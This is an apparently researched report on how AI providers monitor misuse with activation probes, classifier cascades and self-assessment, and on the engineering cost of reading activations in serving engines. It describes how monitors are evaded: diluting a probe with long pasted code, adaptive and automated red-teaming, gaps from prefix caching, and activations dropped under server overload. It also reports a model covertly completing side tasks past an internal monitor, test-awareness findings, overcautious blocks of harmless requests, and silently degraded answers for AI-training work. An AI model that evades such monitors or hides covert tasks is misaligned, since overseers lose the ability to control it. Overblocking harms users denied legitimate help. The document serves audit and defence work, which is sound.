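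The skill of the attackers matters too. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. Such tools have since improved. In a 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reports testing an automated red-teaming system against three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. On eight questions per generation, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties had run for weeks or months. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of safety now than it was in January.

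### Google's problem with long prompts

Google DeepMind built its probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and studied only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's probe also monitors the model's answer. Their main difficulty was long prompts, because Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens. A prompt of that length might contain several whole code repositories and one sentence of instructions.

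Averaging across tokens can hide one suspicious token among ten, and it almost completely hides a single sentence in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens. An attention probe only partly solves this problem. For example, a harmful request might take up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt that is otherwise code. Even if the probe gave each token of the request a thousand times the weight of each token of code, the request would receive only about a tenth of the total weight.

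Training on long prompts would help, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold, because the activations no longer fit into the memory of the chips. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its token scores. Their MultiMax probe takes the maximum:

score = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small network has transformed it, and each of the H vectors v detects a different kind of evidence. Harmless code around the request cannot lower a maximum, no matter how much of it there is.

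It can push one up, however. If one harmless token in 100,000 happens to score above the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them. The probe that Kramár and colleagues finally selected is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so that several neighbouring tokens have to agree. The results show both failures and the compromise:

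| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Best stretch of ten tokens (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the one trained on long prompts, though it had seen none in training. The probe in the second row matters most to anyone who buys or audits a monitor, because its results on short prompts look respectable, but an attacker could defeat it by pasting in enough code.

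### Two thresholds

Google's cascade differs from Anthropic's in what the probe may decide alone. Write p for the probe's score and τ₁ and τ₂ for a lower and an upper threshold. The verdict is

harmless, if p ≤ τ₁  
whatever the language model decides, if τ₁ < p < τ₂  
harmful, if p ≥ τ₂

Anthropic's probe can clear a request by itself, but every exchange it flags as suspicious goes to the classifier. Google's probe can either clear a request or classify it as harmful by itself, and requests go to the language model only when the probe's score is uncertain. The language model is an ordinary Gemini model prompted to look for harmful requests. Its answer replaces the probe's score, whereas Anthropic averages the probe's and classifier's scores.

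Kramár and colleagues compared monitors using a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy ordinary users. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.0% when it read every prompt. The selected probe had an error of 2.6%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that passed about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

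They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula above, a cascade that passes on 8% of cases, of average length, would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone. The fiftieth presumably comes from a setting that passes on fewer or shorter cases.

Monitors perform much worse against people who adapt to them. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. In an automated red-teaming test, the selected probe missed 42% of harmful prompts, Flash missed 21% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%, so the problem is not limited to probes. The probe also missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns of conversation. Google still deployed probes, which was reasonable because a monitor that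 determined attackers can evade still catches careless ones and makes attacks harder for the rest. But a provider also needs a backup to the monitor, such as checks on accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic also has a method for detecting misuse without a probe, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the server appends a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief assessment that states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation.

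The method takes little compute because the key-value cache, which stores intermediate vectors from the conversation, is still in memory. Claude therefore has to read only the instruction and write a few tokens, whereas a separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation. This adds less than 2% to the compute of serving the model, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

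In a sense, self-assessment is an internal-state monitor that outputs text. It works from the same stored vectors as the monitors of Oldfield and colleagues. An API customer could ask Claude the same question at the end of a chat, but could not reproduce the training. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first fine-tuned Claude on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct flags, categories and priorities.

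On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because these figures measure agreement with another model, they can't show what kinds of misuse that model overlooks. However, Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so it evidently does more than reproduce its teacher model's judgements.

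A false-positive rate of 1% is twenty times the entire flag rate of the probe system, which is too high to justify refusing requests. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety staff. One false flag therefore does little harm to an honest customer, but repeated abuse brings an account to the staff's attention. According to the report, the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

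The same method did poorly as a live filter, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the report, attackers learn from a refusal which attempt failed, and they try again until one gets through. They learn nothing from silent flags. The probe is therefore suited to interrupting answers, because it is quick and quiet enough, while self-assessment, which is slower but can put a reason into words, is suited to reviewing accounts.

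Self-assessment also improves as models get larger. Across four model sizes, again at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of violations it caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. It also caught kinds of misuse that Anthropic had removed from its training data, including more than 80% of fraud violations. A probe learns one direction from its labelled examples and has no general knowledge to apply to other kinds of misuse.

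But the method assumes that the model will report problems. Zhang and colleagues apply it only to misuse by users, where that assumption is modest. Using it to detect a model that was deceiving its user would require a large assumption, because the model would have to report on itself.

### What the companies say about their current models

By autumn 2026 Anthropic had extended the cascade from weapons to cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The verdicts of the probe and the model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by agents because it considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

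Fable, which anyone can buy, and Mythos, which is reserved for vetted organisations, have identical weights but different safeguards. When the cascade blocks a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the cascade fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, and it does not report separate results for Fable. The argument that the public release is safe therefore depends in good part on an activation monitor. The drawback is a wide margin of error, and Anthropic acknowledges that the cascade will continue to block some harmless work.

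The next version kept this division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because of strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, finds that the safeguards are the only difference between the two models.

Anthropic also reads activations before release, when it looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the Mythos 5.2 card describes an investigator with tools for reading internals, who reviews transcripts of test conversations, and a judge who scores each one from 1 to 10. In 43% of the transcripts, the score for awareness of being tested was 6 or higher, meaning that the internal readings connected this awareness to a concrete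 choice. For Mythos 5.1, the figure was 35%. However, the main pipeline the September card describes for monitoring the model's everyday use inside the company relies on a language model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of covert side tasks, Mythos 5.1 got past that monitor 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it.

OpenAI used a similar two-tier system, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of its disclosures. In 2025 its biology safeguards began with a fast classifier that decided whether a conversation was about biology, and only those conversations went on to a second check that used more compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI calling the first tier a "topical classifier model", which could mean a small text monitor or a probe. Tillman and Mossing's work on GPT-4o shows that OpenAI can build probes, but not that it uses them to monitor deployed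 models. Cunningham and colleagues contrasted OpenAI's topic filter with their own probe, which looks for jailbreaks. Anthropic seems to have moved towards OpenAI's approach with its cybersecurity probe, which escalates traffic for being "cyber related".

Google's published error rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its models have since reached version 4. Because each probe is specific to one checkpoint, the rates are better evidence of how well the method works than of how well Google's current monitors do.

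### What can outsiders check?

The methods are open to inspection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and any competent group could train the same kind of probe on an open-weight model. Outsiders can't inspect the reported figures in the same way, because the 1% overhead, the 0.05% flag rate and the 78% detection rate all come from Anthropic's own models, traffic and labels. The 2025 forerunner gives only illustrative compute figures for two of its probes and for a classifier with a single retrained layer, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the model's architecture.

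Outsiders can attack the system and see what gets through. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI red-teamed versions of Constitutional Classifiers++, and Anthropic runs a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. These tests can refute a claim of robustness, but when an attack fails, the attacker cannot tell whether the probe or the classifier caught it or the model itself declined. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an outside study of misuse monitors, says its researchers have no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems and recommends studying such parts separately.

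Customers notice some of the false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" moved its author from Fable 5 to a weaker model. At first, when users asked for help training frontier language models, Anthropic degraded the answers without telling them. It switched to visible downgrades after protests. Visible downgrades let users collect examples of mistakes, but they would need the total volume of traffic to work out how often mistakes occur. They also can't see what the monitor misses or which flags go silently to a reviewer.

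Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that Anthropic itself made public in August 2026. Benchmarking the classifier would not have caught the lapse, because the classifier had not failed. An auditor would have needed records of which traffic passed through which safeguard.

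The same month, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). Before publication, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the model began by disclosing its conflict of interest.

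## What does reading activations cost, and what gets in the way?

Anthropic reports a total overhead of about 1% for a safety system built around a probe, but Anthropic controls the software that serves its models. Many other hosts run a general-purpose serving engine, a program that feeds many users' requests through a model at the same time. The designers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, aimed to produce as many tokens per second as possible and gave little thought to people who might want to read a model's activations. For a host that uses one of these engines, nearly all the overhead comes from getting the right activations to the probe, and the probe's own calculation adds very little.

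### The probe's arithmetic

A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, like those of McKenzie and colleagues, needs about 16,000 operations per token. The model itself needs 140 billion, which is 8.5 million times as many. A linear probe that read all 80 layers would need about 1.3 million operations per token, still one part in 100,000 of the model's total.

Measured times are less favorable to probes. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, attached probes of increasing complexity to a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They ran 2,000 prompts through it one at a time, generating one token for each. They also timed the usual alternative, in which a separate guard model reads the prompt before the main model does.

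| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a pooling probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With a probe that learns which tokens and layers to weight | 31 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With an attention probe of 35 million parameters | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With a guard model of 780 million parameters | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With a guard model of 8 billion parameters | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

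The pooling probe has only about 3,000 parameters, yet it added 12% to the time. The attention probe has about 1% as many parameters as the model and added 52%. You can't predict either figure by counting operations, partly because a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, has to start a small program called a kernel for nearly every step of a calculation. Starting a kernel takes time however little work it does. The attention probe did perform better on a set of toxic prompts. It scored 84.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 73.5 for the pooling probe and 82.2 for the smaller guard model.

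Any check looks slow relative to a one-token reply. If the model wrote several hundred tokens, a single check of the prompt by a probe or a guard model would take up a small part of the total time. The guard model would still need extra memory, which was 16 GB for the largest one.

### Moving the numbers

The engineer who describes vLLM's own capture feature, Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, gives an example of how much data is involved. The model is Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. Saving four layers for one request of 8,192 tokens takes

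8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 268 million bytes

or 268 MB. At about four bytes per token, the text of the same request takes up some 33 KB, so the activations are about 8,000 times as large. For Llama-3.3-70B, one layer comes to 16 KB per token and all 80 layers to 1.3 MB.

Activations are first stored in the GPU's own memory, which the chip can read at thousands of gigabytes per second. Copying them to the rest of the computer is much slower, because the PCIe link carries only tens of gigabytes per second. Leaving them on the GPU uses memory that would otherwise hold the key-value caches of conversations in progress, so each gigabyte of saved activations reduces the number of people the host can serve at once.

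Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much a model slows down when the link fills up. They tested their capture tool, DMI, on a model that was only reading prompts, which is when activations appear fastest. The model ran 13% to 32% slower with a small set of capture points. With all 325 points, including the large attention patterns, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown, but recording only some of the requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test.

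A monitor rarely needs 325 capture points. A probe that reads one layer and runs on the GPU sends only a single score over the link, so the link's speed hardly matters.

### Why an ordinary hook fails

In a research notebook, reading an activation takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, the library that most open models use, lets a programmer attach a hook, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. The model processes one prompt at a time, so row 12 of the layer's output belongs to token 12. Serving engines gain their speed by giving up this simple arrangement of prompts and tokens.

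Inference engines process several prompts at once whenever possible. According to *OrigaMI* (2026), an engine assembles a new batch for every forward pass and stacks the tokens from all the requests in one table, with a row for each token. A request may contribute hundreds of rows during prefill, when the model reads the prompt, but only one during decode, when it writes the answer. Engines also split long prompts into chunks and spread them over several passes, so that one customer's 300-page document doesn't delay everyone else's answers. Row 12 may therefore belong to one customer in this pass and another in the next.

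Reading activations slows inference most when it conflicts with compiled execution. Normally the computer's main processor starts each GPU kernel separately, and when the kernels are short the GPU spends much of its time waiting for instructions. A CUDA graph, a feature of Nvidia's chips, removes this wait by letting the engine record a whole sequence of kernels once, then replay it with a single command. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the replay needs the same operations, table sizes and memory addresses as the recording, so an engine with 31 tokens to process may add a dummy token and use the recording made for 32. Engines commonly use graphs for decode, and process prompts without them because prompt lengths vary too much. No Python code runs during a replay, so a Python hook doesn't run either. The simplest way to restore the hook is to run without graphs, which engineers call eager mode.

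Estimates of that penalty differ widely. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compared the two modes on a 7-billion-parameter model that served one request at a time. Graphs made an H100, a fast data-centre chip, 1.26 times as fast. They made the much slower L4 only 1.03 times as fast, because reading the weights took so long that the waits between kernels hardly mattered. The penalty was much larger in *ProbeX*, an open-source project that runs a linear probe inside both engines. With one request at a time, eager mode raised the time per token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. Real engines do more work between kernels than a bare test program, and eager mode may also switch off other optimisations, which would explain part of the difference.

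The slowdown is smaller on busy servers, because a large batch spreads the waiting over many tokens. According to ProbeX, *vLLM-Lens*, a research plugin in a UK government code repository, also runs in eager mode. Its developers found it about 20% slower than plain vLLM when generating 1,000 completions in bulk and saving one layer's activations for every token.

ProbeX avoids this penalty by adding a custom operation to the model that copies one layer's activations to a fixed address on the GPU. The engine can record the operation as part of the graph because it involves no Python and its table sizes never change. This added almost no time per token, and the copied activations matched those from an ordinary research library almost exactly.

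Even a hook that fires may read the wrong values. A probe for layer 31 needs the running total h₃₁. To save time, vLLM's Llama-type layers postpone their last addition and merge it with the first step of the next layer, so each layer returns two tables that sum to the running total. Khatri (2026) warns in *Undercurrent* that a simple hook takes the first table, which holds only m₃₁, the perceptron's contribution. The list has the right length, so nothing crashes and the probe keeps producing meaningless scores. Khatri's own tool adds the two tables and won't run if the output has an unfamiliar shape. Before each release, it must reproduce a research library's activations to within 0.1%.

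Compressing a model can also make a probe go wrong unnoticed. Many hosts store weights at lower precision to save memory, which slightly changes every activation. ProbeX found that the standard 8-bit and 4-bit methods did not harm its probes, but a crude 4-bit rounding lowered the AUROC of a privacy probe by 0.23.

Large models are harder to probe because they do not fit on a single chip. If the engine gives each chip different layers, the probe has to run on the chip that holds its layer. If it splits every layer across chips, some intermediate results exist only in pieces. But the chips add up their pieces of the running total at the end of each layer, and each then holds a full copy, so vLLM-Lens captures it on only one chip. Its developers used this method to test three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, using four machines with four H100s each. The 371 test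 conversations took under four and a half minutes. Size alone therefore does not prevent a host from probing a model if it already has the hardware to run it.

### Matching rows to customers

Khatri's Undercurrent, released in November 2026, is an open-source library for running probes on live traffic, but it doesn't include any probes. On a shared server, its main task is to match each row of the activation table to the user it belongs to.

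Before every pass, vLLM's scheduler lists the requests in the batch, the number of tokens it has already processed for each, and the number it will process now. Undercurrent goes down the list and counts. Suppose that the batch contains three requests:

| Request | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this pass | Rows in the table | Positions in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, writing an answer | 120 | 1 | 0 | 120 |
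| B, reading a long prompt | 512 | 256 | 1–256 | 512–767 |
| C, writing an answer | 30 | 1 | 257 | 30 |

Counting starts from zero, so position 120 is A's 121st token. If A finishes after this pass, B's next chunk starts at row 0 and all the other row numbers change too, so Undercurrent repeats the count for every pass. It raises an error for an unrecognized request, because a wrong match could attach one customer's alarm to another's account.

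The calculation takes very little time, but Undercurrent has to read parts of vLLM that have no official documentation and may change with any release. Version 0.1 supports only one minor version of vLLM and runs only in eager mode. Khatri has validated it only with the whole model in a single worker process. Khatri has timed the probes on a laptop and makes no claim about their overhead on a GPU, so the saving that ProbeX found is not yet available in Undercurrent.

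### Inline and asynchronous monitoring

A host that has the right activation must decide whether generation should wait for the probe. In Undercurrent, an inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop the request, while an asynchronous probe processes a copy of the activations as the model continues generating.

For inline probes, Khatri gives the delay per pass as approximately

delay = m₁(c + p₁) + m₂(c + p₂) + …

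where mᵢ is the number of activations that probe i reads in the pass, c is the time to copy one of them off the GPU, and pᵢ is the time that the probe takes to score it. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula, but the number of customers affects m. Suppose that copying and scoring together take 0.1 ms and that 50 customers share the batch. One probe on one layer then adds 5 ms to each pass. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 ms per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, so the delay would be severe. A probe that stays on the GPU can score all 50 rows with one multiplication. Khatri plans to add such probes.

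An inline probe may also hang. The operator can set a time limit and choose whether the request then continues unchecked, which suits a monitor of answer quality, or stops, which suits a safety check. On vLLM, however, a slow probe delays every request in the batch, including other customers' unrelated requests. Khatri advises against such timed waits on a busy server.

After a probe detects a problem, vLLM generates at least one more token before it stops the answer, or a few under heavy load. The current pass is already running when the probe reads the activation, and vLLM checks for cancelled requests only when it schedules the next pass. If the engine and the monitor run in separate processes, the activations reach the probe only after the pass has ended, which can add another pass of delay.

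The extra token makes no difference in a harmful essay of 800 words, but it could matter for an agent if it completes a command to delete a file. The host can prevent this with any model it serves by holding back the text or command until the verdict arrives. Customers who stream the answer would then see it slightly later.

Asynchronous probes do not normally slow the answer, but they may miss part of it. Each probe has a queue that holds 32 activations by default. When the queue is full, Undercurrent either drops the oldest or newest activation and counts the drop, or makes the model wait. Losing a few activations is acceptable for statistics or a nightly review of accounts. But a probe that must catch one harmful sentence in a long answer may miss it if activations are dropped, and an attacker who can overload the server may be able to cause this.

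### Three ways to get activations out of vLLM

vLLM now has a capture feature of its own, and it exists for a commercial reason. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which Schmitt-Ulms puts at up to two to five times as fast. Draft models guess better when they can see the large model's activations, so vLLM already had a channel that passes them on. The capture feature plugs a dummy draft model into that channel. The dummy makes no guesses and simply stores what it receives, and a second component writes it to disk.

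The first version of this vLLM feature saved only the prompt's activations, and the engine had to wait while it wrote them. According to the later documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, customers can now request the answer's activations too, and vLLM writes activations in the background. The documentation also requires the host to turn off the splitting of long prompts, although Schmitt-Ulms had listed support for it as an advantage of the design. The reply contains the name of a file on the server instead of the activations, so the feature helps only someone who can read the host's disk. Its stated purposes are training draft models, copying one model's skills into another, and offline analysis, and it cannot stop an answer.

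Some models come with a small extra layer for guessing tokens. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses this layer as a monitor to classify conversations, training only 16,000 to 20,000 additional parameters per task. The method is meant to improve on probes that read only the last token, which do less well when the evidence is far back in the text.

IBM's vLLM Hook is a plugin that runs monitors and can also alter activations. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, timed it on a detector of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in a document or web page meant to take control of the model. The detector reads a few attention heads, the parts of the model that show which tokens it is weighting most heavily. A run took 1.060 seconds without detection, 1.072 seconds (1% more) with vLLM Hook, and 1.153 seconds (9% more) with an additional call to the same model as a text monitor. In this demonstration,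 the millionfold difference in arithmetic made a difference of only eight percentage points in waiting time.

Yu and colleagues' tool, DMI, works inside CUDA graphs, as ProbeX does. A recorded operation copies each activation to a separate buffer on the GPU, and another thread moves it to main memory while the model continues. Capture slowed one model's decode steps by 5% with this buffer, and by 64% when Yu and colleagues removed it and used Python instead. ProjectDMX's follow-up post, *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, compares DMI with vLLM's own extraction feature on an A100 chip that was only reading prompts.

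The published figures look contradictory until one sees what each test captured and who ran it:

| Tool and test | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| DMI, one point in every layer, batch jobs | 1.0–3.3% | DMI's developers |
| DMI, seven points in every layer, batch jobs | 0.4–6.8% | DMI's developers |
| DMI, many kinds of activation, prompts only | 2.4–14.0% | DMI's developers |
| vLLM's own feature, all layers, prompts only | 20.4–41.7% | DMI's developers |
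| vLLM Hook, selected attention heads | 1% | IBM |
| vLLM Hook, all layers, one request per second | 10–15 times the wait for the first token | DMI's developers |
| vLLM-Lens, one layer, bulk job | about 20% | its own developers |
| ProbeX, one layer, one request at a time | about 0% | its own developer |

vLLM Hook appears in the table with both the second-lowest cost and by far the highest. IBM recorded a few attention heads, whereas Yu and colleagues made the plugin copy every layer and wait for each copy to finish. They also tested version 0, which relied on Python hooks. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, dated 4 November, report that the plugin now builds capture into the graphs by default and has only "a small decoding overhead", but they give no figure. IBM has its own comparison with vLLM's feature, and it too favours the home side. On the project page, IBM's *vLLM.hook*,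 the plugin is faster when a monitor needs only the last token, and it leaves more GPU memory for the cache.

The comparison between DMI and vLLM's feature also calls for caution. It leaves out the overhead of storing the data. ProjectDMX reports that DMI captured 13 times as much data as vLLM's feature while slowing the model less. In Qwen3-4B, the model tested, each activation has 2,560 numbers, or about 5 KB. vLLM's feature saved 37 activations per token, so DMI would have captured about 2.5 MB per token. At the reported 24,000 tokens a second, that is nearly 60 GB a second, roughly twice what an A100's PCIe link can carry, so much of the data probably stayed on the GPU or was discarded during the test.

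No outside group has run all these tools on one machine with one probe, the test a host would want before choosing. The safest conclusion from the table is that a host should capture as little as possible and do it inside the graph. Yu and colleagues' figure of about 6% for live traffic at moderate load comes from capturing every layer, so it is a cautious estimate for a host that needs only one.

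DMI is still a research preview. ProjectDMX's *DMI* lists support for three families of models, with online monitoring among the plans for later.

### Text that the monitor never sees

Engines save a lot of computation through prefix caching, which avoids processing the same text twice. When a user sends the tenth message of a chat, the request contains the previous nine messages and their answers. The engine has already processed these and may still have the results in its key-value cache. It finds the longest stretch at the start of the new request that matches text in the cache, loads the stored vectors and processes only the rest. *FrontierReplay* (2026) lists the usual cases: earlier turns of a conversation, an agent's instructions and tool results, and documents that users ask several questions about. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Moonshot all use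 prefix caching, as do vLLM and SGLang.

The cache holds keys and values, the vectors that later tokens need to attend to earlier ones, but not the residual-stream activations that a probe reads. The engine doesn't recompute those activations for cached text, so a probe meant to score every token has no input for most of the request.

ProbeX measured the gap on SGLang with requests that shared long openings. Probes that needed tokens from inside the prompt missed 94.4% of what they should have read. Agents can reach similar shares. One that adds 2,000 tokens at every step and resends its whole history has 98,000 of its 100,000 tokens cached by step 50. Probes that read only the last token of the prompt had no gap, because the engine always recomputes that token and its activation was practically the same with or without the cache. Forcing the engine to recompute everything also closed the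 gap, but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2, so the host would need more than twice as many chips for the same traffic.

A better remedy is to score the text when the engine first processes it and store the score next to the cached vectors. A language model processes text from left to right, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, and its score stays valid for every later request that begins with the same text. Most probes don't need a stored score for every token. A probe that averages scores needs only the sum so far and the number of tokens, and one that takes the highest score needs only the maximum so far. These values take up a few bytes, whereas the cache for Llama-3.3-70B holds about 330 KB per token.

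A host that stores the activations themselves can reuse them when it installs a new probe, which it can't do with the old probe's scores. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a cache that keeps activations in main memory, and the dummy draft model in vLLM's own feature has a similar effect on the GPU. Storing activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B adds about 5% to the size of the KV cache, or 10% at the higher precision that LMCache uses.

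Either remedy requires someone to connect the monitor to the cache. Undercurrent creates a fresh probe for every request, which keeps customers' data separate but leaves the probe without a score for text cached by an earlier request. The monitors of Oldfield and colleagues and Anthropic's self-assessment avoid this problem by working instead from the cached keys and values, which cover the whole conversation. An auditor examining a host's monitor should ask how it treats cached text, because testing with fresh prompts would not reveal the gap.

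### Which hosts can afford capture?

A developer or cloud company with its own serving engineers can realistically monitor all its traffic. The engineers have to write an operation that fits into the graph, keep the probe on the GPU and store scores with the cache. This takes considerable engineering work, and someone must check it again after each engine update, but once it works it adds little overhead to each request.

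A small host, such as a hospital with its own server, is more likely to use a ready-made plugin and accept the slowdown from eager mode. If the time per token rises by 194%, from 7 ms to about 21 ms, the model still writes almost 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. The hospital probably also has spare capacity at most hours, so few people would notice the delay.

Companies that sell cheap access to open-weight models have the hardest time. They keep their chips as busy as they can, so if they lost 20% of their throughput, they would have to buy a quarter more hardware to serve the same customers. They need to capture activations inside the graph as much as a large developer does, but they have fewer engineers to build this and would earn no revenue from it unless customers asked for monitoring.

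### Sending a score or sending activations

All these estimates assume that the probe runs where the activations are. Sending activations to an outsider takes far more time and bandwidth. vLLM-Lens can return them to the client over an ordinary web connection. Its package page, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, describes a format that encodes the numbers as text, which makes them a third larger without compression. The 268 MB from Schmitt-Ulms's example would become about 358 MB and take about three seconds to send at one gigabit per second. At a million such requests a day, the host would have to send more than 350 terabytes daily.

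A score takes four bytes, or 4 MB a day for the same million requests. A customer or auditor could also supply their own probe instead of relying on the host's. A linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights and a bias, which fit in a file of about 16 KB. They could send that file to the host once and receive a score with every answer. Running a hundred such probes would take about 1.6 million operations per token, or about 1/85,000 of the operations the model itself performs.

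Training the probe also requires activations, but not many. The last-token activations of 10,000 labelled prompts, at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, come to 164 MB, less than for the single request in Schmitt-Ulms's example. A host can therefore reasonably cite data volume for not streaming activations from live traffic, but it is a weak reason to refuse an outsider a sample.

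## What can API customers and their users see, and why are activations withheld?

A company that builds a product on Claude, GPT or Gemini receives the model's text, some safety information and, with certain models, token probabilities. It doesn't receive activations or any score that the provider describes as coming from a probe. This is based on the API documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud as of the dates in the table, all between April and November 2026.

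| Provider and date of documentation | Token probabilities | Safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 24 and 30 November 2026 | None shown | A category and a short explanation when a classifier refuses |
| OpenAI, 10 September 2026 | Optional, on some models | Scores from a separate moderation model, on request |
| Google Cloud, 30 April 2026 | Listed, but Gemini 3 models do not return them | Probability and severity scores for each kind of harm |

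### What a response contains

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer whose request triggers a safety classifier learns the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", but gets no score. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when Claude itself declines, it writes an ordinary reply. Customers can therefore tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from Claude, but if it came from a classifier, they can't tell whether the probe or the text classifier was decisive.

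API customers can't see when a safety monitor flags an exchange but the flag doesn't lead to a refusal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons a response can end, and the field with safety details is empty for all of them except a refusal. In the cascade that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, over 99% of the probe's alarms would not have shown up in the response.

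When Anthropic refuses a request before producing any output, it charges for the request only in categories where it measures few false positives. These categories include biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifiers block legitimate work more often.

Google and OpenAI return numerical safety scores to API customers. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* includes a probability score and a severity score for each category of harm, but doesn't specify what kind of classifier produces them. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lets the customer name a moderation model to score the input and output. That model is separate from the one that answers, so it is a text monitor.

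Token probabilities are the closest thing to internals that any of the three providers offers, and customers can't rely on them. On Google's forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why two recent models returned none. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied that this was intended for all "3.X models". On OpenAI's forum, users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed with a server error.

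In the sycophancy experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers worked almost as well as the full internal-state monitor, though it was erratic in their second task. An API customer could calculate this gap with almost no computation if the provider returned the probabilities of both answers.

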